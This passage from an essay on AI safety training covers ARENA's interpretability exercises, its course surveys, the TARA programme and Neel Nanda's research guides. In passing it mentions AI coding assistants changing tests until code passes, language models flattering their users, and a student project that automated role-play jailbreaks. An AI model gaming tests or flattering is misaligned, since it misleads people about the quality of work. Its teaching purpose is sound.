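return pattern.diagonal(-(n - 1))[-n:].mean()
```

This line takes the diagonal 49 places from the main diagonal and averages its last 50 cells. ARENA usually gives exercises a difficulty rating and a suggested time, so a learner who has spent an hour on a ten-minute exercise knows to ask for help.

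Some exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site by the AI company Anthropic, take a different approach. The reader sets the individual parameters of an attention head by hand to make it carry out a given task. This requires a precise understanding of how a head works, but it's slow and doesn't teach anyone to search a real model. ARENA's helper functions let people get to a real model quickly. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner working through Hilton's curriculum reports finishing its interpretability exercise in about eight hours, most of it spent on ARENA's material on the subject. The learner found ARENA's helper functions useful.

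### Activation patching

A high induction score shows where a head attends, but the head may still have no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. ARENA teaches a method for this called *activation patching*. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, unlike its parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next.

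ARENA's example comes from a published study of how GPT-2 decides which of two people is receiving something. The learner needs two prompts that differ in one detail:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second. The learner subtracts the model's raw score for "John" from its raw score for "Mary". Suppose this difference is 3 for the clean prompt and −3 for the corrupted one.

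The learner runs the clean prompt and saves all the activations. Next, they run the corrupted prompt but replace one activation with the saved clean one, and let the model finish its calculation. If the difference is now 1.5, that activation has restored most of the original answer. The formula puts every result on the same scale:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75

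A result of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Results can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched difference of −3.6 gives −0.1, so that patch pushed the model slightly further towards "John".

The learner repeats this for every layer and every position. The prompt has 15 tokens, counting the start marker and the comma, so with 12 layers that makes 180 runs, which is quick for a model this small. These are invented results for patching everything the model holds at one position:

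| Position | Before the first layer | Halfway through | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third name ("John" in the clean prompt, "Mary" in the corrupted one) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The last word, "to" | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Any other word | 0 | About 0 | 0 |

Learners can predict the first and last columns in advance. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the third name, so patching that position turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the last position alone. If a program gets either column wrong, it has a bug. From the middle column, learners discover where in the network the information moves from the name to the end of the sentence. They then patch individual attention heads to find the ones that move it.

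Patching results are easy to misread. If the clean and corrupted differences are close, say 0.2 and 0.1, the formula counts a change of only 0.1 as 100% recovery. The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. If the learner used random words instead of a sentence with one name changed, patching would also pick out activations involved in grammar, because those would differ. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore the answer, but some of them may not be necessary, since other heads could do the same job if one failed.

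### What the exercises decide for the learner

The induction exercise builds on a lot of earlier research. Learners know from the start that induction heads are worth looking for, but the researchers who discovered them did not, and found them while taking apart very small models with one or two layers.

The learner also knows that an answer exists. If none of the 144 heads has a high score, the fault must be in the code, because other people have found induction heads in GPT-2. A researcher who gets the same result while studying a new behaviour can't tell whether the code is wrong, the score measures the wrong thing, or the model doesn't work that way. It can take weeks to find out, and sometimes the right decision is to give up. A learner could finish every exercise in the chapter without having to decide whether to give up.

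Third, ARENA provides the tests for checking a result, such as repeating random tokens or changing a single name. These ideas are clever but look obvious afterwards. Whoever devises such a test has to consider what else could produce the same result, whereas a learner only has to run it. Being given the test matters more than being given the code, which AI assistants can now write quickly.

The evaluations chapter shows how much the format depends on exercises having a right answer. A program can check whether a function returns the correct average, but not whether a set of questions measures a model's willingness to deceive. In the eighth course, participants said the evaluation exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track, and some wanted clearer guidance on what makes a good evaluation. ARENA can fix part of the problem by polishing the exercises,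 but the rest comes from the subject, because learners have to judge the quality of an evaluation without a test.

McDougall has tried to build some uncertainty into the exercises. In the emergent misalignment set, learners receive a failed experiment in *steering* (adding numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour) and have to explain what went wrong inside the model. This is closer to research than most exercises, although the learner still knows that the experiment failed and that an explanation exists.

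Exercises may also influence which questions people choose to study later. O'Rourke and McDougall thought mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. The programmes had good reasons to teach it, since it offers quick feedback and many open problems and rarely needs expensive computers. But O'Rourke and McDougall wanted a better balance of topics, which ARENA's newer chapters on evaluations and alignment science partly provide.

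### The project week and the hackathon

In the last week of the course, participants do a capstone project. ARENA encourages them to replicate a research paper related to the course, and it also supports well-defined projects of their own. Teaching assistants are still available, but nobody has divided the work into functions or written tests for them.

Replicating a paper leaves participants some of the decisions that the exercises make for them. The paper supplies the question and the answer, and its graphs serve as a rough test. But participants have to decide what to build first and which details matter, and work out whether a different result comes from a bug or from something the paper leaves out. The physicists Collins studied were in a similar position when they tried to build a TEA laser, except that participants can often download the code.

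Participants make the remaining choices themselves in an original project. ARENA suggests, for example, using patching to study another behaviour, or improving *path patching*, a variant that changes only the signal between two particular parts of a model. In the second course, one group looked inside a network trained to solve mazes to understand why it sometimes pursued the wrong goal. Another group automated a way of getting chatbots to produce harmful text by having them play a character. Several people continued their projects long after the course ended. The projects had outside mentors, who probably helped participants choose questions they could make progress on.

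A week is very short for research. Someone who picks a bad question on Monday may not realise until Thursday, when it is too late to pick a better one. In the eighth course, participants also used the week for career talks and meetings, and several asked for more project time. That course also included a hackathon, and participants valued having two chances to run a project from start to finish. A second project is probably more useful than extra days on the first, because people can apply what they learned from choosing badly.

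O'Rourke and McDougall wanted a standard way to judge the projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity, and code quality. Such marks would be better evidence of research skill than the self-ratings that ARENA's reports still mostly rely on.

### Partners and teaching assistants

On most days of the London course, participants work in pairs. One usually types while the other watches, asks questions and makes suggestions, and they swap regularly. A partner notices habits that no test covers, such as printing the shape of every array before using it or reading an error message from the bottom up. Both habits are relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which people could write down but rarely think to. Participants in the eighth course credited pair programming with passing on skills that were not in the curriculum.

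Pair programming depends on a good match. If one partner is much faster, the other may spend all day watching. Every evening, participants spend about two minutes on a form that includes questions about the day's pairing, and ARENA feeds the answers into an algorithm that matches people who work well together. Even so, opinions in the eighth course varied more on pair programming than on any other part of the programme.

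The teaching assistants help with confusion that the author of an exercise didn't foresee and so didn't write a hint for. They can look at the learner's screen and ask what the learner thinks the code is doing. Participants call an assistant over with a "summon TA" command in Slack, so they get quick feedback on their questions as well as their code. Each day starts with a lecture. About ten of the 26 people who finished the eighth course criticised the lectures, mostly for going too fast, and a similar number praised them. Some suggested that participants read the material first and use the lecture time for questions.

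Other organisations have recreated parts of the ARENA programme using its free notebooks. TARA (2026), a part-time programme in cities across Asia and the Pacific, teaches the curriculum over 14 weeks, with in-person sessions on Saturdays for people who are working or studying. ARENA also runs a Slack group where people studying on their own can ask questions, though they will probably wait longer for an answer than they would in person.

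### How often ARENA has to rewrite it

Karpathy's recipe is still useful after seven years with almost no changes. ARENA's material needs much more upkeep because it teaches current research methods and has to run on current software. ARENA says that the leading techniques in AI safety can become "obsolete within a matter of months". In early 2026 it hoped to hire someone full-time to keep the curriculum up to date.

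The chapter on fundamentals has changed least, while McDougall and his colleagues have replaced, split or dropped much of the rest. The second course spent four days on training models across many processors, but participants disliked using ready-made libraries that hid the details. The team dropped the chapter and moved its most important parts elsewhere. By 2026 the interpretability notebook on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, had grown so long that McDougall split it in two. One participant in the eighth course asked whether interpretability should still take up so much of the time, given where the industry was heading.

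ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without AI assistants, because people need to write operations like attention themselves to understand them. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall keeps some of that view but now leans towards letting learners use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that the notebooks still have advantages over giving a research paper to a coding assistant, because their code has been tested, so learners lose no time on broken software, and their explanations connect each method to the rest of the field. He also wants learners to become sceptical of results, since an assistant that keeps revising its code may change the test until the code passes.

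This advice creates two new problems. A passed test used to be fairly good evidence that the learner understood the function, but now it may show only that an assistant could write it. Beginners who are free to skip exercises also have trouble judging which ones are worth doing before they have done them. An experienced teacher could mark a small core of exercises that everyone should write by hand. The induction score would be a good candidate, because the assistant and the learner are likely to make the same mistake, which still produces a convincing list of heads.

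## What ARENA's surveys show

ARENA publishes a report after each London course. The four latest reports cover 110 people who took the course between April 2025 and June 2026. ARENA asked each group nearly the same questions, but most of the answers are participants' opinions of their own skill.

### The questionnaire

Participants fill in one questionnaire before the first day and another on the last day. They rate themselves on each skill from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). Some questions cover a whole field, such as reinforcement learning, and others a single task, such as building a particular kind of program. ARENA compares the average scores before and after.

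ARENA tests applicants' coding before admitting them but doesn't test participants' skills at the end. The admission test consists of programming puzzles, so repeating it wouldn't show whether someone had learned interpretability. A better test would give participants an hour to find planted mistakes, such as the off-by-one error in the induction score.

The surveys have no comparison group either. Few people would learn reinforcement learning in five weeks without deliberate study, so the course probably caused most of the rise in confidence. But nobody knows how much the same people would have learned by studying the free notebooks on their own for five weeks.

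The people who run the course also write the reports, and they can match answers to individuals. For example, ARENA's report on the fifth course mentions that the same two participants answered one question with a 10 both times. After five weeks with their teachers, participants may not want to disappoint them. Given what Sitzmann and colleagues found about self-ratings, a rise in confidence is closer to Kirkpatrick's reaction level than to his learning level.

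### Four courses compared

| Course | Applicants | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | About 350 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 (+2.7) | 3.2 → 6.4 (+3.2) | 3.9 → 7.5 (+3.6) |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | About 280 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 (+2.4) | 3.2 → 5.8 (+2.6) | 4.2 → 7.0 (+2.8) |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | About 370 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 (+3.3) | 4.0 → 7.0 (+3.0) | 4.5 → 7.9 (+3.4) |
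| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 (+2.7) | 3.0 → 6.0 (+3.0) | 3.7 → 7.3 (+3.6) |

The ninth course is still under way, so it has no final ratings yet.

The reports contain a few inconsistencies. ARENA's report on the seventh course gives about 330 applicants for the fifth, not 350. The report on the eighth gives the final interpretability score as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another. The report on the sixth gives two starting scores for interpretability, 3.7 and 3.4, and two for evaluations, 4.2 and 3.9. The lower figures match those of the fifth course, so ARENA probably reused the old text without updating them. These inconsistencies don't change the overall finding that confidence rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points in every field and every course.

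Differences in gains between courses are weak evidence about the teaching. ARENA describes the sixth and seventh courses as structurally almost identical, yet confidence in interpretability rose by 2.4 points in one and 3.3 in the other. Differences between the participants could easily explain that gap. The eighth course used the greatly expanded material and its gains were no larger, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence against the material.

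ARENA doesn't interpret the starting scores consistently. It took the seventh group's high self-ratings as a sign of an unusually strong group, but attributed the eighth group's lower ratings to the modesty of its many doctoral students from other fields. Both explanations may be right, but if modesty can lower a starting score, it can also make the later gain look bigger.

### Confidence in tasks and confidence in fields

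Participants' confidence usually rises more for the tasks they practise than for the field as a whole. In the eighth course, their confidence that they could build a deep Q-network (DQN) rose from 3.3 to 7.9, while their confidence in reinforcement learning generally rose from 3.0 to 6.0. A DQN is a program that learns, for example, to play a simple game by estimating how much reward each possible move will bring.

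The next table compares the rise for one task in each field with the rise for the field itself. The interpretability task is identifying a *circuit*, a group of parts inside a network that together produce some behaviour.

| Course | Identifying a circuit / interpretability | Building a DQN / reinforcement learning | Designing an evaluation / evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | +4.0 / +2.7 | +4.2 / +3.2 | +4.8 / +3.6 |
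| 6.0 | +3.7 / +2.4 | +3.4 / +2.6 | +3.5 / +2.8 |
| 7.0 | +4.5 / +3.3 | +3.2 / +3.0 | +2.9 / +3.4 |
| 8.0 | +3.6 / +2.7 | +4.6 / +3.0 | +3.1 / +3.6 |

The task rose more in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions are in evaluations, in the two most recent courses.

The exceptions may come from the limits of the scale. Before the seventh course, participants rated themselves 6.4 out of 10 for designing an evaluation, which left room for a rise of 3.6 points. The score rose by 2.9, or 81% of that room. Their score for evaluations in general started at 4.5 and rose by 3.4, or 62% of the possible 5.5. Measured this way, the task shows the larger gain in all twelve comparisons, though the margin is narrow for evaluations in the eighth course, at 62% against 57%. This measure assumes that a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale, which seems likely but isn't certain.

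Participants may learn little beyond what the exercises rehearse, which could explain the pattern. Someone who has built a DQN with hints and tests knows they can build one, but may not know how to choose a learning method for a new problem, or why a program that worked on one game fails on another. If so, the smaller rise for the field fairly accurately reflects how narrow their learning was.

The wording of the questions could produce the same pattern. "Build a DQN" describes a task that a person either can or can't finish, while "reinforcement learning" has no obvious boundary. As people learn more about a field, they discover more that they haven't covered, so a rating of 10 seems further away. In the eighth course, 16 of the 26 participants rated themselves 10 at the end for building a one-layer toy transformer. They presumably meant that they could do it, not that they were among the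 world's experts at it, whereas a 10 for interpretability would be a much bigger claim.

Before doing any exercises, participants rated themselves higher on the task than on the field in all twelve comparisons, which gives this explanation some support. Another clue is a question about understanding the core concepts of reinforcement learning, which is specific but doesn't ask anyone to build anything. In the eighth course, that score rose by 4.1 points, much closer to the 4.6 for the DQN than to the 3.0 for the field. The result was less clear in the sixth and seventh courses, where it rose by 2.9 points in each, about as much as the field.

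Wording therefore probably explains a good part of the difference, but the surveys can't show how much. ARENA could find out by also asking how confident participants are in a specific task that the exercises don't rehearse, such as repairing a training program they have never seen. If confidence in that task rose as much as confidence in building a DQN, the wording would be the likelier explanation. If it hardly rose, the exercises would seem to teach narrowly. Having participants repair the program would be a better test than asking about their confidence.

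The evaluation scores measure self-reported confidence, which is not the same as skill. By the end of the eighth course, participants rated themselves 8.1 on average for designing evaluations, although some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a good evaluation from a bad one.

### Whether participants misjudged themselves

People may also change how they use the scale during the course. Suppose a participant rates herself 5 for reinforcement learning at the start, then discovers how large the subject is and decides that 3 would have been fairer. If she rates herself 7 at the end, the questionnaires record a gain of 2 points, but she believes she gained 4.

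Some participants in the sixth course raised this problem. ARENA accepted that the ratings might understate what they had learned and called the issue difficult to solve. In the seventh course, it added a question about how accurately participants had rated themselves five weeks earlier, to allow for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it about right.

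In the eighth course, most participants thought their first ratings had been broadly accurate. A sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, and only two said they had overestimated. ARENA had worried about the opposite pattern. If the minority who reported underestimating are right, their starting scores were too low and the recorded gains for the eighth course are slightly too large.

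These answers also need caution, because participants were recalling what they knew five weeks earlier and had just finished a course they enjoyed. ARENA could ask participants to rate their starting level again at the end of the course. This would give two estimates of each person's gain, and the difference between them would show how much the results depend on changes in how participants judge themselves.

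### The 9.6 weeks of self-study

On the last day, ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. In the eighth course, their estimates for the four taught weeks added up to an average of 9.6 weeks, about 2.4 times as long.

| Subject (one week in the course) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
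| Interpretability | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The totals are guesses, even though they look consistent. Nobody in the survey has studied the same material both with and without teachers and a partner. To answer the question, participants have to judge what level they reached, which they can't do reliably, and then imagine reaching it alone.

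The difficulty of the material does not easily explain some of the individual figures. For example, the estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks in the seventh course to 2.4 in the eighth, although ARENA had just added three topics. ARENA gives no reason for the fall. Participants who got through only half of the week's material may have estimated the time for that half. Better AI assistants may also have made studying alone seem quicker.

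The comparison between subjects is more believable than the totals, because the same people made all the estimates and any general optimism would affect every subject. Evaluations had the lowest estimate in three of the four courses and tied for the lowest in the other. After the fifth course, ARENA acknowledged that participants felt the evaluations week was the easiest to have done on their own. Reinforcement learning had the highest estimate in the eighth course, at 3.3 weeks. Someone who can get help with only part of the curriculum would probably benefit most from help with reinforcement learning or interpretability.

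The question also assumes that people studying alone would finish. One participant in the eighth course said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. Without the five weeks in London, someone like that would probably give up partway through, and an estimate in weeks doesn't measure the benefit of finishing.

### Who gets in

The people who gave these ratings were not typical learners. For the eighth course, ARENA chose 35 of its 571 applicants, or about 6%, based on their applications, a coding test and interviews. Eight couldn't come, 27 started and 26 finished. (The report's summary lists 30 offers instead of 35.) Twelve of those who finished had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

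ARENA looks for technically able people who are likely to work in AI safety rather than in AI generally. It advertises mostly where such people will see it and says the course is not for complete beginners. This makes sense for a programme with about 30 places, but it limits what other learners can conclude from the results. People who passed the coding test probably learn faster from the exercises than those who failed it. Someone studying alone with less programming experience would probably take longer than 9.6 weeks, even if that guess was right for the people who made it.

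ARENA's selection process also produced a possible comparison group that it hasn't used. Over the four courses, 26 people passed the same tests, were selected and wanted to come, but didn't attend because of visas, jobs or other personal circumstances. Sending them the same two questionnaires five weeks apart would have given ARENA some idea of how much such people improve without the course. The groups wouldn't be perfectly matched, since someone who turns down a place for a job may spend those weeks very differently from someone without a visa. But the comparison would take very little work, and giving both groups a practical test would make it much better.

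### Jobs

If the course helped someone get a job in the field, that job would count as a result, the highest of Kirkpatrick's levels. At the end of the eighth course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. ARENA states that all six received their offers before the course began, so the course can't have got them hired, though it may make them better at those jobs.

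Eight people in the fifth course had confirmed positions, and most of them had their offers before they arrived. ARENA says they came largely because the material would help them do the work. They would be a good group in which to measure behaviour, since ARENA could ask them six months later which of the methods they use.

The number of participants who say that ARENA led to a job or a hiring process is a better guide to its effect on careers. In the eighth course, six people were being considered for jobs, and two of them said this came directly from being at the course or in the building it shares with AI safety organisations. In the seventh, four people were in hiring processes, and one of them said the same. In the sixth, one participant had found a part-time role through ARENA, and at least two more had started recruitment processes because of it. Across the three courses, that is at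 least six of 82 participants.

This count is probably too low, because ARENA asks on the last day of a five-week course and most hiring takes longer than that. Another eight participants in the eighth course were applying for jobs, and five planned to. But many participants would have applied without the course. ARENA had chosen them partly for their commitment to AI safety, and before the course each group's average confidence that it was the right field for them was already between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10.

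In its call for applicants to the ninth course, ARENA lists organisations where former participants now work, including Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list shows only that some participants do well afterwards, because it doesn't include how many people tried to get such jobs or how often similar applicants who didn't take the course succeeded.

### The same exercises on Saturdays

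TARA, the part-time programme that uses ARENA's notebooks, ran its first course in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants attended full-day sessions on Saturdays and studied for an average of about three and a half more hours a week. They worked in pairs, with one teaching assistant helping remotely. They covered about one day of ARENA's material per week, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning and kept the last three weeks for projects.

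TARA was much less selective than ARENA. It chose 21 of 46 applicants based only on their written applications. Nineteen finished, a high rate for people giving up their Saturdays for three months. To finish, they had to attend at least 10 of the 14 sessions and present a project.

Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, and those who finished got 165 back. The deposit may partly explain why people stayed, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the teaching and the partners. Other courses could copy the idea cheaply.

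Completion is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it records something people did, but it doesn't reach Kirkpatrick's learning level. The projects could provide evidence of learning if someone outside the course marked them for quality. TARA had hoped that more than a quarter of them would be good enough to publish. Its report lists the topics, such as testing whether a model knows what it knows, and mentions that one participant was turning a project into a research paper, but it doesn't give marks.

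Participants rated their likelihood of recommending TARA at 9.43 out of 10 on average, which measures their reaction to the program. Of the 19 who finished, 15 felt more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before, and one felt less motivated, mainly because the material was hard.

TARA's confidence question differs from ARENA's. Every week, participants rated how confident they were that they could explain the key ideas to a newcomer. This is a good question because imagining an explanation makes people check what they understand. Most answers were between moderately and very confident, and the hardest week was on a network trained to play Othello. But TARA didn't ask the question before the course, so there is no measured gain to compare with ARENA's.

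TARA participants estimated that they would have had a 41.8% chance, on average, of finishing the curriculum alone, and nine of the 19 put their chance at 30% or lower. TARA concludes that its structure "proved essential". That is too strong, because the estimates are guesses by people who had just finished and may have wanted to believe that their Saturdays were well spent. Still, the estimates fit the comment from the ARENA participant who valued the structure more than the speed. In both programmes, people seem to think that a timetable and a partner kept them working on exercises that anyone can do free at home.

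TARA has also tracked participants after the course ended, which a last-day survey cannot do. According to *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, nine of the 15 graduates TARA tracked from 2025 had a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. TARA advertises this as 60%, above the target of more than 50% in its funding application. But the pilot had 19 finishers, so four are missing from the count. The share would be 47% if none of the four found a position and 68% if all of them did.

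The figure is closer to a measure of outcomes than anything ARENA reports about jobs, because outside organisations chose these people. However, some participants already worked in machine learning research when they started, and TARA has no comparison group, so it is unknown how many would have found a position without it. The link between the programme and jobs is clearer in the original report, where three participants had part-time AI safety roles that they got through experience from their projects.

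In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (2025), the organisers also claim that their model keeps at least 70% of the quality of a full-time residential programme. They don't say how they arrived at this number, and their surveys don't measure it. They are more careful about cost, reporting 899 Australian dollars per participant for the pilot but noting that the true cost was much higher because the organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants. They also concede that they should have tested applicants' coding, that they sometimes matched partners badly, and that they gave people too little help with what to do next.

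TARA is now better placed than ARENA to run a proper comparison. According to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, it had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026 and had room for nine more. That is close to the 90 or so people such a comparison needs. TARA also called for applicants to a second round that summer, and in a year with two rounds it could decide by lottery who goes first.

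## Neel Nanda's guides to starting interpretability research (2022–2025)

ARENA's exercises come with a question, a test and a solution, and learners lose all three when they start their own research. Neel Nanda's guides are mostly about that change. Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 people in four years, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is easier to learn alone than most fields because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results.

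### From a list of skills to a timetable

The series starts with *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, which Nanda and Smith wrote to reassure people who, in their view, wildly overestimate the skills they need. They expect readers to understand a matrix as a rule that turns one vector into another, know how the chain rule produces gradients, and be able to fit a straight line to data in PyTorch. The hardest task is building GPT-2 from a template with tests, without copying and pasting. They consider fast.ai's introductory course good but more work than necessary.

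Nanda's next guide, from the same early period, set a measure of success for each step. For example, learners had to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits and understand 80% of the solutions in Callum McDougall's tutorials. They also had to spend at least a third of their time writing code. After that they could analyse a published paper in detail, read more widely in the field, or choose a problem from Nanda's list of 200 open problems, which he graded by difficulty. He told beginners to choose one that looked far too easy, because their sense of what is easy would be badly wrong.

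In September 2025 Nanda published a much longer guide, which relies more on time limits than on measures of success.

| Stage | Time | Work | Moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month, or about 200 hours | Build GPT-2, learn the main techniques, do selected ARENA exercises | When the month is up |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Throwaway projects of one to five days each | Gradually, as the projects grow |
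| Sprints | One to two weeks each | More ambitious projects, with public write-ups of the good ones | Drop the project unless it is going very well |

Someone working full-time would therefore start a first sprint within about two months. Nanda sets a deadline because he often sees people, especially academics, spend months reading papers before they write any code. He thinks a project shows learners which gaps in their knowledge matter, and that they can go back and fill those.

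Nanda sets one test for the first month, since a time limit doesn't show whether learners are ready. They should be able to explain four techniques correctly to a friend or a language model, and code them on GPT-2 with as much help as they need. The techniques are activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (which learners need to use but not train), and collecting the texts that most strongly activate a part of the model. He suggests reading one paper very carefully and skimming the rest.

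Nanda expects learners to use language models throughout, but warns that the models tend to flatter. He suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the text and asking for brutal criticism. When he tried this on one of his own blog posts, the feedback had sections called "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". For ARENA's exercises, he wants learners to write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor. McDougall, the other person most associated with the material, is now less strict about this.

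The mini-projects start from other people's ideas. One is to repeat, on a newer model, a study that found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Another is to find the secret word in models that a researcher trained to hide one. Nanda advises beginners to avoid anything that needs a lot of computing power, and to spend at least an hour after each project writing down what worked, what didn't, and what they would do differently.

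### Skills in order of feedback speed

Nanda decides what to learn first by asking how soon a learner finds out whether they did it well.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to abandon a direction; spotting a bad idea before working on it |
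| Months | Having good research ideas |

A person who runs ten small experiments a day gets 2,000 results in 200 working days, while a person who chooses a new project every three months sees how four choices turn out in a year. If both skills improve at the same rate per attempt, the person running experiments will improve far sooner. Nanda therefore advises learners to practise the skills with fast feedback and to "cheat" on the slow ones by extending a paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

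This is a sensible order, but it relies on fast feedback being reliable. In the ARENA exercise on induction heads, a learner with an off-by-one error gets a convincing but wrong list of heads within seconds. Nanda partly allows for this by rating some parts of the fast skills as slow to learn. He thinks interpreting one result is quick to learn, but noticing that a result only seems to support a claim takes much longer. Beginners could easily miss that qualification and conclude after 2,000 quick experiments that they are good at interpreting them.

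AI assistants also complicate this order. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models are bad at expert work but pretty good at junior-level work, and much of that junior work consists of the fast skills he wants beginners to practise. He thinks anyone who doesn't use AI for code after the learning exercises is making a mistake, though he recommends rewriting the most important experiments by hand before publishing, in case the assistant introduced a bug. A learner who follows this advice will debug far less code than one who started in 2022, and may need to seek out debugging practice.

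### Four phases of a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides a project into four phases. The researcher chooses a problem (*ideation*), finds out which questions are worth asking (*exploration*), tests a specific hypothesis (*understanding*), and then reduces the findings to a few claims and convinces other people of them (*distillation*).

One of his examples shows the difference between the middle two. A researcher might start by wondering what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat. That question is too vague to test, so the researcher tries many small experiments and may come to suspect that the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the message. An experiment could disprove this hypothesis.

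Junior researchers often get stuck, Nanda thinks, because they are exploring but believe they should already have a hypothesis. They feel lost without a plan, although he says more than half of a project can go on working out what is happening. He gives them rules for keeping up the pace:

- Make a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough.
- Before any experiment that takes more than half an hour, stop and look for a faster way to learn the same thing.
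- After two hours without learning anything, try another approach.
- After two or three dead ends, it is fine to change the problem.

In the sprints he allows more time, with five hours before changing approach and two days before seriously considering another project. These numbers are useful because a beginner can't yet tell when a search has gone on too long. But nobody has tested them, and some problems take longer than two days to produce any results.

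When a researcher has a hypothesis, Nanda wants them to spend five minutes listing ways it could be false. In another *My Research Process* post, he warns that being too unsceptical feels just like doing research. He is especially suspicious of exciting results. Suppose that 30 of a beginner's 100 findings are true, and that 10% of the true findings and 30% of the false ones look exciting. Then 3 true findings and 21 false ones look exciting, so only 12.5% of the exciting findings are true, compared with 30% of all findings. These figures are invented, but exciting findings are less likely to be true than findings overall whenever false findings are more likely than true ones to look exciting.

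### The happy and sad prompts

One exercise in the 2025 guide is to make GPT-2's writing happier by steering. For this, the learner needs the *residual stream*, the list of 768 numbers that the smallest GPT-2 keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to.

1. Ask a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 on each prompt and save the residual stream halfway through, after the sixth of its 12 layers.
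3. Average the saved numbers over the happy prompts, do the same for the sad ones, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a chosen number, the coefficient, and add it to the residual stream while GPT-2 continues some new text.
5. Ask a language model to rate how happy each continuation is, and check that the score goes up.

A made-up model with two numbers instead of 768 shows why this can work. The first number reflects mood, and the second reflects whether the text is about football.

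| Prompt | Activations |
|---|---|
| Happy, about a wedding | 3, 0 |
| Happy, about winning a match | 3, 4 |
| Sad, about a funeral | 1, 0 |
| Sad, about losing a match | 1, 4 |

The happy average is (3, 2) and the sad average is (1, 2), so the football number cancels out and the steering vector is (2, 0). With a coefficient of 2, activations of (1.5, 1) become (5.5, 1), which is happier but no more about football. If both happy prompts had been about football and both sad ones about funerals, the vector would have been (2, 4), and the steered model would mostly write about football. The numbers in a real model don't have such clear meanings, but the same thing happens when the two sets of prompts differ in something besides mood.

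Averaging over 32 prompts of each kind also reduces chance differences. If one number varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 32 has a standard deviation of √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25. With two prompts of each kind, it would be 1.

Nanda mentions two traps. The first token of a prompt often has abnormally large activations, so learners should leave it out. If the first token's numbers were 30 times the size of the others in a ten-token prompt, it could contribute 30/39, or 77%, of the total. The other trap is the coefficient, which has a large effect and needs a range of values. These invented results show what a learner might see:

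| Coefficient | Happiness with the steering vector (out of 10) | Happiness with a random vector of the same length | Readable continuations with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 95% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 60% |

A learner who looks only at the score would choose 10, but would switch to 5 after reading the text and noticing that the rating model gives high marks to "happy happy happy".

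The last two columns are not part of Nanda's exercise, but they follow from his general advice to read the data and compare against simple alternatives. He cites a published method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The method seemed to depend on a meaningful vector, but later work showed that a random one did just as well if it was large enough to break the model. He also wants anyone who promotes a steering vector to show that it beats changing the prompt. If starting the prompt with one cheerful sentence makes GPT-2's text just as cheerful, the vector isn't needed for that purpose, though it may still reveal something about how the model represents mood.

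The exercise falls between ARENA's exercises and real research. Learners know what should happen, but they aren't given the code or a test, and a rising score can have several causes. Deciding which comparisons to run gives them practice in experiment design.

### What Nanda thinks only experience or a mentor can teach

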